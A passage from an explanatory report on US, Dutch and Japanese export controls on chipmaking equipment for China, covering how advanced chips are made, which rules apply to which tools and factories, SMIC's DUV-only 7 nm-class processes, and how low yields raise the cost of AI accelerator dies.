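# US export controls on chipmaking equipment and Chinese firms' reliance on foreign foundries

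## How advanced chips are made, and who makes them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. The Netherlands and Japan, each home to one of the five largest machine makers, later adopted parts of them. Kwang and Lee write in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the United States aims to limit China's ability to design and make advanced chips. The most important chips here are AI accelerators, which are processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series.

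Besides the controls on chipmaking tools, two other sets of US rules affect the same chips. Chip controls restrict the sale of finished accelerators and the memory they need, and foundry rules determine which chips a factory outside China may make for a Chinese customer. One claim about the tool controls is that they mostly push Chinese orders to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Testing that claim requires knowing how factories make chips and which factories can make advanced ones.

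### Designers, foundries and nodes

Most companies that sell advanced chips don't own a chip factory. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei are "fabless" firms, which design chips and order them from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Fabless firms use foundries largely to avoid the cost of owning a factory, or fab. A single fab can cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on sales of chipmaking machines to China.

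Foundries sell their manufacturing processes by node, a generation of technique named in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a denser chip, which fits more transistors (the switches that do the computing) on a given area and uses less electricity for the same work. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. US rules classify logic chips, which compute rather than store data, as advanced if they are made at the 16/14 nm node or a newer one. Older nodes are still widely used in cars, factory equipment and weapons, where durability and price often matter more than density.

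### From wafer to accelerator

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, which is then covered with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. The light chemically changes the resist where it falls, and a chemical bath then washes part of the resist away. An etching machine uses gas or liquid chemicals to carve the pattern into the film underneath. At some layers, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust its conductivity.

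Cleaning and polishing machines prepare the surface for the next film. Inspection machines measure the lines, check that the layers are aligned and look for defects, so engineers can catch faults before spending weeks building on top of them. Then the cycle begins again. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and ASML's *How microchips are made* says that going from design to mass production takes hundreds of steps and up to four months.

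Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen large dies to thousands of small ones, and big AI processors are near the low end of that range. Not every die works, and the share that do, called the yield, largely determines the cost of each usable chip.

AI models move enormous amounts of data between processor and memory, so an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory stacked in layers, right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM closely in one package. Either the foundry or an OSAT, a company that packages and tests chips from other firms' fabs, does this work. China is strong in conventional packaging and testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts four Chinese companies among the ten largest OSATs by 2024 revenue. A single Chinese accelerator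 can therefore involve a designer in Beijing, a foundry in South Korea and a packaging company elsewhere, so rules that aim to stop it have to specify which of those firms needs a licence.

### Why the finest chips need EUV

Lithography determines how small the pattern can be. The machine is a projector that shrinks. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and lenses or mirrors focus a reduced image onto the wafer. The finest detail the machine can print, $R$, follows Rayleigh's equation, which Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For EUV* gives as

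$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture (how widely the optics can gather and focus light), and $k_1$ is a factor that engineers reduce with better resists and optical techniques.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. The best of them, immersion machines, hold a thin layer of purified water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Because $k_1$ cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, one pass cannot print lines finer than about 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 13 nm for the models now in high-volume use.

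Before EUV was ready, chipmakers got past the DUV limit by patterning the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, they split a dense pattern into two sparse ones, print and etch the first, then print and etch the second in the gaps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* says this reduces the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, by about 30%. A more sophisticated version prints once, deposits a film along both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two thin lines in place of one, or four if the deposition and removal are repeated.

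Multiple patterning adds steps. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm. Each extra exposure is another chance to misalign a layer, so yields tend to fall, and each extra etch and deposition uses machine time that could go to another wafer. EUV prints the same layer in fewer steps, which is most of its commercial appeal.

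How far DUV can go depends partly on how much a chipmaker will pay. The older Semiconductor Engineering article says 193 nm light stops being viable at 5 nm, while Tom's Hardware says multi-patterning can reach 5 nm at enormous cost. The difference matters a good deal for China, whose factories have DUV machines but no access to EUV.

Advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV. Even at TSMC's 3 nm node, according to Tom's Hardware, EUV patterns only a handful of critical layers and immersion DUV patterns most of the others. ASML sold 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. A factory that lost its supply of DUV machines would therefore struggle to make chips at any advanced node, with or without EUV.

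### The five toolmakers

ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron together hold an estimated 80–85% of the market for chipmaking machines, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and the other three are American. KLA specialises in inspection and process control. The table shows the other main machine types and CSET's figures for each country's share of world sales in 2024.

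| Machine | Main suppliers among the five | Share of sales by suppliers' country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |

Chinese suppliers have a foothold in etching and deposition but a negligible share in lithography, which CSET calls the critical constraint for China. Average shares also make the Chinese position look somewhat stronger than it is. Chinese firms had under 1% of the market in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one atomic layer at a time and matters most at the newest nodes.

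Few companies make chipmaking equipment because the machines are very hard to build and newcomers have few ways to learn. An EUV source fires a powerful laser at droplets of tin, and mirrors carry the resulting light to the wafer. ASML buys its optics from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively be unable to do business if that supply ended. Works in Progress' *The World's Most Complex Machine* describes ASML's pursuit of EUV as a huge gamble on an unproven technology. Toolmakers improve their machines by watching them run in busy fabs, where they keep engineers on hand to service them, so the firms that already sell to TSMC and Samsung learn fastest. As a result, the ranking of toolmakers barely changes. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* has the same five companies at the top as the year before,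 in a market of $136.2 billion.

It is convenient for Washington that three governments, if they agree, can cut a country off from most of the machines an advanced fab needs.

### Which foundries can make advanced logic

TSMC leads the foundry market by a wide margin. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, SMIC 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan 3.9% and GlobalFoundries of the United States 3.2%, according to The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover every node, old and new, so SMIC's near-tie with Samsung is a poor guide to either company's ability to make advanced chips. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines were running at full capacity, mostly for AI servers.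 Intel also makes advanced logic chips, mainly for its own processors, and offers capacity to outside customers through a foundry arm.

The Chinese foundry SMIC makes advanced logic chips with DUV machines and no EUV. One of them is the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei designed. Kwang and Lee call it the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025. They also cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which judged that the chip performs about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

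### Huawei at TSMC

Before the tool controls, Chinese designers that wanted the best manufacturing went abroad, and Huawei did so on the largest scale. TSMC made most of the processors designed by Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon. TSMC does not name its big customers, but its annual reports give their shares of revenue. Its second-largest customer accounted for less than 10% in 2017 and 2018, and 14% in 2019. Caixin's *Other Customers Could Fill Gap Left By Huawei, TSMC Chief Says* (2020) identified that customer as Huawei. Analysts cited by the Taipei Times (2021) also identified Huawei as the second-largest customer in 2020.

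According to TSMC's accounts, sales to its second-largest customer rose from NT$152.9 billion in 2019 to NT$167.4 billion in 2020, even though TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September 2020 to comply with a new US rule. If that customer was Huawei, TSMC sold it over 50% more per month in the eight and a half months before the cutoff than in 2019, most likely because Huawei was rushing to stock up.

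TSMC easily made up for the loss. Its chairman, Mark Liu, had told shareholders that June that other customers' orders could fill the gap, and the company's total revenue for 2020 rose by a quarter. Huawei had far fewer alternatives. It had begun moving some production to China. According to Gizchina's *TSMC declines to comment on Huawei's shift to SIMC* (2020), TSMC made the Kirin 710 phone chip on a 12 nm process, and SMIC made its successor, the 710A, at 14 nm. The 710A was a mid-range chip, and SMIC's process was less dense than TSMC's.

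Chinese designers were already ordering from foreign foundries before the 2022 tool controls because those foundries were better, so orders at TSMC after 2022 cannot by themselves show that the controls sent anyone there. Huawei, the Chinese designer with the most orders to move, had lost access to TSMC two years before the controls and could not legally go back.

### Four routes to computing power

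A Chinese company that wants to train or run large AI models can get the computing power in four ways, and US rules now affect all of them.

A Chinese firm can import finished accelerators from Nvidia or another foreign supplier, as far as the chip controls allow. This is the simplest route because other companies have already designed the chip, manufactured it and supplied the memory.

A Chinese company can have its chip designs made abroad. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, is a Samsung customer, according to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. The designer gets a more advanced manufacturing process than any factory in China can offer, but US law can still restrict the chip because TSMC and Samsung use American technology. In November 2026 both manufacturers paused some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone chips,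 while they applied for US licences under new rules.

Chinese firms can have their chips made in China, as Huawei does with SMIC. This route doesn't depend on foreign foundries, but it requires a large number of chipmaking machines, so the equipment controls affect it directly. It also requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the chip controls restrict.

A Chinese firm can also rent computing power abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can buy the accelerators and let the firm use them over the network, so that no chip enters China. For years the controls applied to the hardware, which left this route largely open. A rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 extends them to renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, above a set amount of computing power, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre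 in the world that serves Chinese-headquartered companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) shows that the rule also tightens the terms on which foundries and OSATs may deliver advanced chips.

A developer can combine these routes and switch between them as prices and rules change. A restriction on one route may therefore reduce the total supply of chips, or may only shift demand to another route. Controls on chipmaking tools restrict only manufacturing in China. If Chinese factories cannot get the machines to make accelerators, do Chinese designers order the chips from TSMC and Samsung instead?

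## What the equipment controls forbid

Whether the equipment controls push Chinese chip designers to foreign foundries depends first on what Chinese factories can no longer buy. This takes some work to determine, because BIS has issued three main equipment rules since 2022, each amending the one before. Whether a sale is allowed can depend on the type of machine, the factory ordering it, the nationality of the engineer who services it, or the country it ships from. BIS may let one Shanghai factory buy a cleaning machine but refuse the same machine to a more advanced factory in the city.

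### The October 2022 rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted particular machines, supplies to particular factories, and work by Americans.

BIS added specified equipment for making advanced chips to the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of sensitive goods. Exporters need a licence to send this equipment to China, whichever factory ordered it. The requirement depends only on the technical specification, so a manufacturer can check a machine once to learn whether it needs a licence for every Chinese customer.

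The factory restriction covers far more goods but fewer customers. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to US export law, even an ordinary pump or valve, if it knows the item will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced ones. In 2022 a facility counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or newer, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
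- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The restriction also covers some sales where the exporter does not know what the factory makes. None of the usual licence exceptions applies. BIS presumes that it will deny an application, but it considers applications for factories in China case by case if their owners are headquartered in the United States or an allied country.

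The restriction on Americans covers equipment that the other two restrictions miss. US export law covers goods with some American connection, and a wholly foreign machine may have none. BIS therefore required US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before they ship such goods to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange the shipment or service the equipment there. BIS relied on an older power to stop Americans from supporting weapons programmes. It argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard for a supplier to tell which of the two it is helping.

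BIS estimated that the tool restrictions would add about 80 licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the controls on advanced chips in the same document. Presumably, few suppliers apply for a licence that BIS has said it intends to refuse.

### The 2023 and 2024 additions

A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machine to the control list and extended the licence requirement to Macau and every other country under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) says BIS apparently added these machines to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had just adopted. BIS also made it easier for Americans to work for toolmakers from the United States and close allies, so an American engineer at ASML no longer needs a personal licence for work that the company may lawfully do.

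The December 2024 package was larger. According to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*, it covered 24 types of equipment and three kinds of software, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The additions included chip factories, Chinese toolmakers and investment companies.

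BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the technical reasons for each addition. Several additions concern multi-patterning, which factories without EUV depend on. BIS listed instruments that measure the alignment between exposures, and machines that deposit dense carbon masks, which keep a pattern sharp through repeated etching. It also listed software that splits a dense pattern across several masks and corrects for optical distortion, because such software can extend DUV below 40 nm. Another addition covers equipment and software that raise the output of existing DUV scanners. Others concern high-bandwidth memory, including the etching machines that drill the deep vertical holes used to connect its stacked layers.

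BIS also changed its test for advanced DRAM. Chipmakers had found ways to store more data in the same area, by using more compact cells or by stacking memory, without reducing the half-pitch and so without crossing the 18 nm line. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if each memory cell occupies less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell-area figure is not arbitrary. A conventional DRAM cell takes up six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch, so at 18 nm its area is

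$$6 \times 18^2 = 1{,}944\ \text{nm}^2 \approx 0.0019\ \mu\text{m}^2$$

The new threshold for ordinary memory is therefore almost the same as the old one, and the density test covers stacked memory. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially in HBM production, without changing which factories the rule currently affected.

One change in the package loosened the rules. BIS judged that some machines on its list, including older immersion scanners and certain etching, annealing and cleaning tools, had legitimate uses in factories that make older chips. It moved them to a new category that it thought did not warrant a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. It also put several new machine types in that category, including the alignment instruments. For all these tools, the buyer's identity matters more than its location in China.

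The package's two new foreign direct product rules extended US law to tools made abroad with US technology or equipment. BIS had found that Chinese companies kept buying such tools. One rule covers the most advanced tools, regardless of who in China buys them. The other covers a much wider range of tools and parts, but only in sales involving Entity List companies that BIS marks with a "Footnote 5".

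Under both rules, a tool is covered if it contains a chip from a plant that uses US equipment. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that nearly every chip plant does, and told exporters to presume that any tool containing a chip is covered. Since all modern chipmaking tools contain chips, BIS in effect claimed authority over every listed machine made anywhere in the world. It then gave up much of that authority, as the case of a Dutch scanner shows.

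### A Dutch scanner for a Shanghai factory

A factory in Shanghai might order an immersion DUV scanner from ASML, which builds it in the Netherlands and ships it from there. Neither the seller nor the route is American, so US law applies only if the machine contains enough American content or counts as a foreign direct product.

US regulations normally ignore American content in a foreign product bound for China if it makes up no more than 25% of the product's value, a limit known as the de minimis threshold. In October 2023 BIS lowered the threshold to zero for certain lithography equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The change covered machines such as the Dutch company ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which align successive exposures slightly less precisely than its best models. A single controlled American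 part was then enough to require a US licence if the scanner was going to a factory that made advanced logic chips. American content probably made up no more than 25% of these scanners' value, since BIS would otherwise have had little need for the change.

BIS exempts a machine from the zero threshold if the exporting country has put that machine on its own control list. The Dutch government listed these two models in September 2024, which moved ASML's licence applications for them from Washington to The Hague.

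If the factory orders a newer scanner, the NXT:2000i or later, the relevant US provision is the foreign direct product rule for the most advanced tools. US law covers the scanner because it contains chips and is going to China. But BIS requires no licence when the exporter is in a listed country and has no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Netherlands and Japan are both listed. BIS reasoned that governments there belong to the international export control regimes and have the legal power to control the tools themselves.

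The Dutch government decides whether ASML can ship its advanced lithography machines to China. It has required licences for the NXT:2000i and later models since September 2023, and it had already blocked exports of EUV machines. At the start of 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two of its newer immersion models, affecting a small number of Chinese customers.

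Japan's controls resemble the Dutch ones. Since July 2023 the Japanese government has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography machines. For most Tokyo Electron tools, a sale to a Chinese factory depends on whether the machine meets the Japanese specification and, if it does, whether the Japanese government grants a licence.

The US provisions still matter as a threat because BIS can take a country off the exempt list. Countries on the list are exempt for the most advanced tools whether or not they control those tools themselves, so a Dutch exporter would keep the exemption even if the Dutch government stopped controlling the machine, until BIS amended its regulations. But the zero threshold for the older scanners returns if the Dutch government removes them from its own control list.

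Whether a US licence is required can depend on the route. A Dutch company needs one to ship an older scanner to a Footnote 5 company from Singapore, which is not an exempt country. It also needs one to transfer such a scanner within China from another owner to a Footnote 5 company. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory that originally ordered it does not count as a transfer.

### Parts, software and servicing

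Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software and regular skilled servicing, so controls on upkeep affect machines that a factory already owns. The factory restriction of 2022 covers both spare parts and whole machines, if US law applies to them. The Footnote 5 rule extends controls to many foreign-made parts and accessories designed for the listed tools.

In December 2024 BIS also clarified that a software key, a code that activates a program or renews a licence to use it, needs the same authorisation as the program it unlocks. If BIS puts a factory on the Entity List and the program now requires an export licence, the supplier cannot send a renewal key without one, even if the factory had been using the program lawfully. The factory can therefore lose the software that makes its existing machines productive.

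BIS controls servicing partly through "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. One is a request to service a machine with an unclear licence history at a factory for which BIS would probably have refused a licence. Another is a request to maintain a tool that was modified for more advanced work after it was exported. BIS also warns suppliers about new customers that share senior managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List, or that want service on equipment designed for one.

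These warnings bind only suppliers whose parts or services fall under US law. American toolmakers have to stop work at an advanced Chinese factory unless they have a licence. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can send their own engineers, with parts that US law does not cover, to the extent their governments allow. This matters a good deal to Chinese factories with many machines they cannot replace.

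### Foreign-owned factories inside China

The 2022 thresholds covered some factories in China that the US government did not want to close. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, has a DRAM factory in Wuxi and a NAND business in Dalian that it bought from Intel. TSMC makes 28 nm and 16 nm chips in Nanjing, and the thresholds classify 16 nm as advanced.

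BIS gave these companies temporary permission to keep importing US tools and then made them "validated end users", a status that lets suppliers ship approved equipment without a separate licence each time. In August 2025 it withdrew that status from Samsung, SK Hynix and the former Intel unit, with 120 days' notice, and TSMC's Nanjing factory lost it soon afterwards. Outlook Business' *US Revokes Export Exemptions for Samsung & SK Hynix*, citing Reuters, reported that BIS intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

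One-year licences replaced the blanket permissions. Around the start of 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC each received US approval to bring tools into their Chinese factories for that year. The factories keep running, but their owners now have to apply every year, and a memory factory that cannot upgrade falls behind its competitors. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, warned that revoking the blanket permissions could create market space for Chinese toolmakers and for rival memory makers such as Micron unless Washington took further steps against Chinese foundries.

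These permissions cover only the tools that go into the factories. Separate foundry rules, which BIS tightened in November 2026, determine whose chips TSMC may make in Nanjing or anywhere else.

### Subsidiaries and sister factories

An Entity List entry has traditionally covered only the organisation it names. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying equipment, even if a listed company wholly owned it. This is a serious weakness in controls on chip factories, because a Chinese foundry can set up a new company for each new plant.

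BIS tried to fix this with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together meet the threshold. Indirect holdings also count. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the strictest restriction on any owner passes to the affiliate, and so does any foreign direct product rule. If a Footnote 5 company held a small stake in a new factory and other listed companies brought the total to half, foreign toolmakers would have to treat the factory as a Footnote 5 company.

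The rule was in force for about six weeks. At a summit in Busan on 30 October 2025, the United States and China agreed to a trade truce under which Washington would suspend the rule and Beijing would suspend its export restrictions on rare earths. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. As that year was ending, the two governments extended the truce, and on 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes. BIS did not revise the rule, so the ownership test will apply again in January unless the agency acts.

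Even if the rule were in force, companies could still find ways round it because it depends on ownership. A listed company could appoint a new factory's board, run the factory and hold 49% of its shares, and the rule would not automatically cover the factory if no other listed party owned shares in it. State funds and local governments finance many Chinese chip plants, which makes such an arrangement easier.

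While the rule is suspended, the main protection against sister factories is the 2022 restriction, which applies according to the chips a facility makes, regardless of who owns it. But BIS treats each building as a separate facility. A company that makes 7 nm chips in one building and 28 nm chips in the next can still buy equipment for the older line that it cannot buy for the newer one. In December 2024 BIS added a red flag for buildings connected so that chips in production can pass between them, but it does not cover separate factories a short drive apart. BIS treats connected buildings as one facility unless the exporter can show that the destination building makes no advanced chips.

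### What Chinese factories can still buy

Most of the exports still allowed are allowed deliberately, because BIS wants to restrict advanced production without disrupting the supply of ordinary chips. A Chinese factory making 28 nm or older chips can therefore still import a great deal of equipment. But many machines work equally well at old and new nodes. BIS used this "node-agnostic" character as a reason to relax the controls on some of them, even though it means a machine bought for 28 nm production could later help make 7 nm chips. Chinese factories had also bought large numbers of machines before the restrictions took effect.

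BIS's answer is to make sellers watch for misuse. A red flag applies when a factory that supposedly makes older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones. A special licence exception also lets certain listed factories buy older equipment, under close supervision:

- the supplier notifies BIS 45 days before shipping;
- it reports the installation within 30 days;
- it confirms every year that the factory is not using the equipment to make advanced chips;
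- if it learns that the factory has switched to advanced chips, it tells BIS within one business day.

Only one factory qualified when BIS introduced the exception. The conditions are sensible, but they put the burden on suppliers that earn money from the factory and see it only when their engineers visit. For the far larger number of factories not on the Entity List, the controls depend mostly on the exporter's own checks.

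Components are another weak point in the controls. A Chinese toolmaker that cannot import a finished etching machine may try to build one from imported valves, pumps and power supplies. The December 2024 rule requires a licence for such parts when they will go into listed types of chipmaking equipment that a Chinese-owned company is developing or producing, even if another manufacturer first builds them into a larger component abroad. But the rule covers only parts on the Commerce Control List. Many industrial components are not on it, and suppliers in other countries can often provide equivalents that US law does not cover.

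The remaining gap is between the United States and its allies. Dutch and Japanese controls mainly restrict listed machines, while American controls also restrict sales based on which factory is buying. Lam Research, for instance, cannot sell an American-made etching machine to an advanced Chinese factory without a licence, even if the machine is too basic for any control list. Tokyo Electron can generally sell a comparable Japanese machine to the same factory, unless US law covers the machine because of its American content or the Japanese government intervenes. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands from much of the 2024 package, so the package did little to change this. A South Korean company, by contrast, needs a US licence to sell the less advanced listed tools to a Footnote 5 factory unless Seoul has equivalent controls. American toolmakers complain that they lose sales while China still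 gets the equipment, and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to make the allies' rules match the American ones.

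## What Chinese foundries can make with the tools they have

SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips in mid-2022, before the October controls, and has improved the process twice since then without an EUV machine. The tool controls have therefore not held Chinese foundries at the 16/14 nm node, but they have made more advanced chips more expensive to produce. The demand left for foreign foundries depends on how much more expensive those chips are and how many of them Chinese factories can make.

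### N+1, N+2 and N+3

SMIC sells its advanced processes under names such as N+1 rather than nanometre numbers. Co-founder Xie Zhifeng describes a series that runs from 14 nm through N+1, N+2 and N+3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). Outside analysts put all three N+ processes in the 7 nm class.

Huawei's last flagship phone processor from TSMC, the Kirin 9000, used a 5 nm process. In 2023 Huawei released the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on N+2, an older class of process than the Kirin 9000's. N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, then moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

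SMIC has published no roadmap for these nodes, so analysts buy phones that contain its chips, slice the chips and measure them under electron microscopes. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025) identified the Kirin 9030's process as N+3 and found it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the Kirin 9030 with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses some EUV. N+3 was slightly denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million.

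Some of that density comes from layout. SMIC builds each transistor with only two fins, the thin silicon ridges that carry the current, and places the electrical contact directly on top of the gate. TSMC's N6 also uses two fins in its dense layouts, but its contact sits beside the gate.

SMIC also looks best when chips are compared by density. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap both to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind, and to Apple's access to newer TSMC nodes.

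Teardowns reveal much less about SMIC's record in AI accelerators. Epoch AI, a research institute that models the supply of AI computing, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Because Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts on a large scale, its accelerator output in 2025 is poor evidence of what SMIC could make. The Ascend 950, in mass production since early 2026, should depend far more on SMIC, and a public teardown of its logic dies would resolve much of the uncertainty about what SMIC can make.

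### Printing 32 nm lines with 193 nm light

Chinese factories own more of ASML's NXT:1980i than any other scanner. It can print lines 38 nm wide with 38 nm gaps, a pitch of 76 nm. One round of self-aligned patterning, the version of multi-patterning that uses deposited films, halves the pitch to 38 nm. Two rounds quarter it, to 19 nm in principle.

N+3 uses nearly all of this range. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 38 and 40 nm in the second and third wiring layers, about as tight as double patterning allows. The lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning. The tightest wiring in TSMC's N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm, so it doesn't need quadruple patterning.

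The fins on N+3 sit 32 nm apart, and Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC probably prints them. In outline:

1. A DUV scanner prints lines 128 nm apart, well within the reach of one exposure, and an etching machine carves them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine coats these temporary lines with a thin, even film. An etch then clears the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
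3. Another etch strips out the temporary lines. The walls remain, 64 nm apart.
4. The factory repeats the coating, clearing and stripping, with the walls now serving as the temporary lines. The new walls are 32 nm apart.
5. An etching machine carves this pattern into the silicon.
6. The scanner exposes the wafer again, with different masks, to mark the stretches of line that the circuit does not need, and the factory etches them away.

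The 32 nm lines come from a single exposure, so they align with one another automatically, but the cuts in the last step and the contacts that connect each layer to the next must be aligned separately. The NXT:1980i can match one machine's exposure to another's within about 2.5 nm. In N+3's lowest wiring layer, the ordinary wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, with gaps of roughly 10 nm between them. An error of 2.5 nm therefore takes up about a quarter of the space that keeps a contact from touching the wrong wire. According to Tom's Hardware, advanced nodes made without EUV cannot tolerate the modest alignment errors that older nodes can.

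The films also introduce errors. The thickness of each wall sets the width of the finished wire, so a slightly uneven coating produces wires of slightly different widths. Ahmad and Wagner take the alternating widths on the Kirin 9030 as a sign of quadruple patterning.

Xie accepts that multi-patterning lengthens production and raises its cost considerably, and he thinks it suits specialised batches better than high-volume consumer goods, although the best-documented N+3 chip is in a phone. Manufacturers that can buy EUV are moving away from the technique. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because single exposures cost less, according to Tom's Hardware.

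### What a low yield does to wafers and costs

Ruined dies are probably the largest cost of multi-patterning. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times in December 2026.

An example shows what the difference means. The inputs below are illustrative, not figures from SMIC. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly

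$$N \approx \frac{\pi r^2}{S} - \frac{2\pi r}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where $r$ is the wafer's radius and $S$ is the area of one die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer and a 650 mm² die, about the size of those in the Ascend 910C, give

$$N \approx \frac{70{,}686}{650} - \frac{942}{36.1} \approx 109 - 26 \approx 82$$

If a wafer holds $N$ dies and a fraction $Y$ of them work, the factory gets $NY$ good dies per wafer, which is about 33 at a 40% yield and 66 at 80%. Making a million accelerators with two of these dies each therefore takes about 61,000 wafers at a 40% yield and 30,000 at 80%.

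If a finished wafer costs $C$ and holds $N$ dies, of which a fraction $Y$ work, each good die costs $C/(NY)$. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, that is about $300 at 40% yield and $150 at 80%. The extra steps also make the wafer more expensive. If they raise its cost by half, a good die at 40% yield costs about $455, three times as much as one made at 80% yield on a $10,000 wafer.

The insiders' comparison may exaggerate the gap for large chips, because yield depends on die size as well as on the factory. A single defect usually spoils a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random with density $D$, which gives a yield of

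$$Y = e^{-DS}$$

Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's defect density at 7 nm is near 0.14, about double that of TSMC's N5 and N6. If this is in defects per square centimetre, the industry's usual unit, the formula gives a yield of 40% for a 650 mm² die, which matches the insiders' figure. Halving the defect density would raise the yield to 63%, not double it to 80%. On that basis, SMIC would need about 1.6 times as many wafers as a better foundry to make the same number of large dies.

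The same formula shows why a foundry can do well with phone chips and badly with accelerators. The table applies the SemiAnalysis density to three Huawei-designed dies, using approximate areas from Ahmad and Wagner and from Epoch AI.

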